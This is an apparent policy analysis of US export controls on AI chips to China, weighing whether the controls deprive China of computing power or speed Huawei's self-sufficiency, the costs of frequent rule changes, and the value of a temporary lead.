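Supporters of the controls argue that chips are China's weakest point and that selling it more of them would give away the US advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these exports would slightly more than double ChinaTalk's total. Actual sales have been much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the October quarter, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

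The Council on Foreign Relations also writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. That looks overstated, because on Epoch AI's figures Huawei would need about a 26-fold increase to match Nvidia's 2026 output. The argument still holds, since even that growth is far beyond what SMIC and China's memory makers can support.

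### The case that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the opposing view, that cutting China off from US chips gives Huawei the customers it needs. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) partly agree. They think the restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

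Some of the figures support Huang. Huawei nearly doubled its production between 2025 and 2026, and overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year before April 2026 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). Epoch AI's study of Huawei describes how this growth could reinforce itself, as Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more developers.

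But IFP, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei is limited by supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, American sales to China would take few orders away from it. IFP adds that Beijing can create demand for domestic chips by restricting foreign ones, and Beijing has since restricted the H20 and H200. China was also subsidising its chip industry years before 2022.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory production grows much faster than analysts expect, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The controls therefore seem to deprive China of more computing power this decade than they cause it to build. That should persuade someone who expects the next four years to decide who leads in AI, but someone who expects the competition to last decades has more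 reason to worry about the software and factories China is developing now.

### The case against frequent reversals

A third argument is that frequent rule changes do more harm than a steady policy would, whether strict or open. It has no obvious leading advocate, but parts of it appear in work by people who disagree about the controls. For example, Epoch AI's smuggling study attributes part of the rise in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to changes in the controls.

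The H20 is the clearest example of a ban that came after China had built up a large stock. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of the chips before the United States stopped sales in April 2025. The ban gave smugglers more customers, and the United States lost the market anyway, because legal sales barely resumed once Washington began granting licences that summer. Gradual tightening has a similar weakness, because buyers who expect a restriction can stock up first, as Chinese firms did with foreign memory chips.

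The controls look poor compared with a strict and stable rule. If BIS had set the present thresholds in October 2022, China could not have legally bought its A800s and H800s, which equal about 155,000 H100s. Blocking its H20s, which equal about 224,000 more, would still have taken a separate restriction. The case against the controls is much weaker if the alternative is open sales and the aim is to limit China's computing power. Even half the sales in Huang's $50 billion market would have given China, in a single year, more than three times the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents it legally bought under the controls.

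### Whether the delay is worth the cost

The value of a delay depends on what the United States and its partners do with it. In cybersecurity, a lead of several months lets defenders use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. That lead may be short. In British government tests described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A military that takes years to put a new system into service gains less from a few months' lead and may care more about how many chips it has to run the system.

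American suppliers have so far made up for their lost sales to China elsewhere. Partner countries have less to offset their costs, and Malaysia, for example, had no vote on the rule that extended the licence requirement to it. Some of these countries may eventually prefer a supplier that imposes fewer checks. Huawei can't take much advantage of that while it can't fill its orders in China, but it could by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned.
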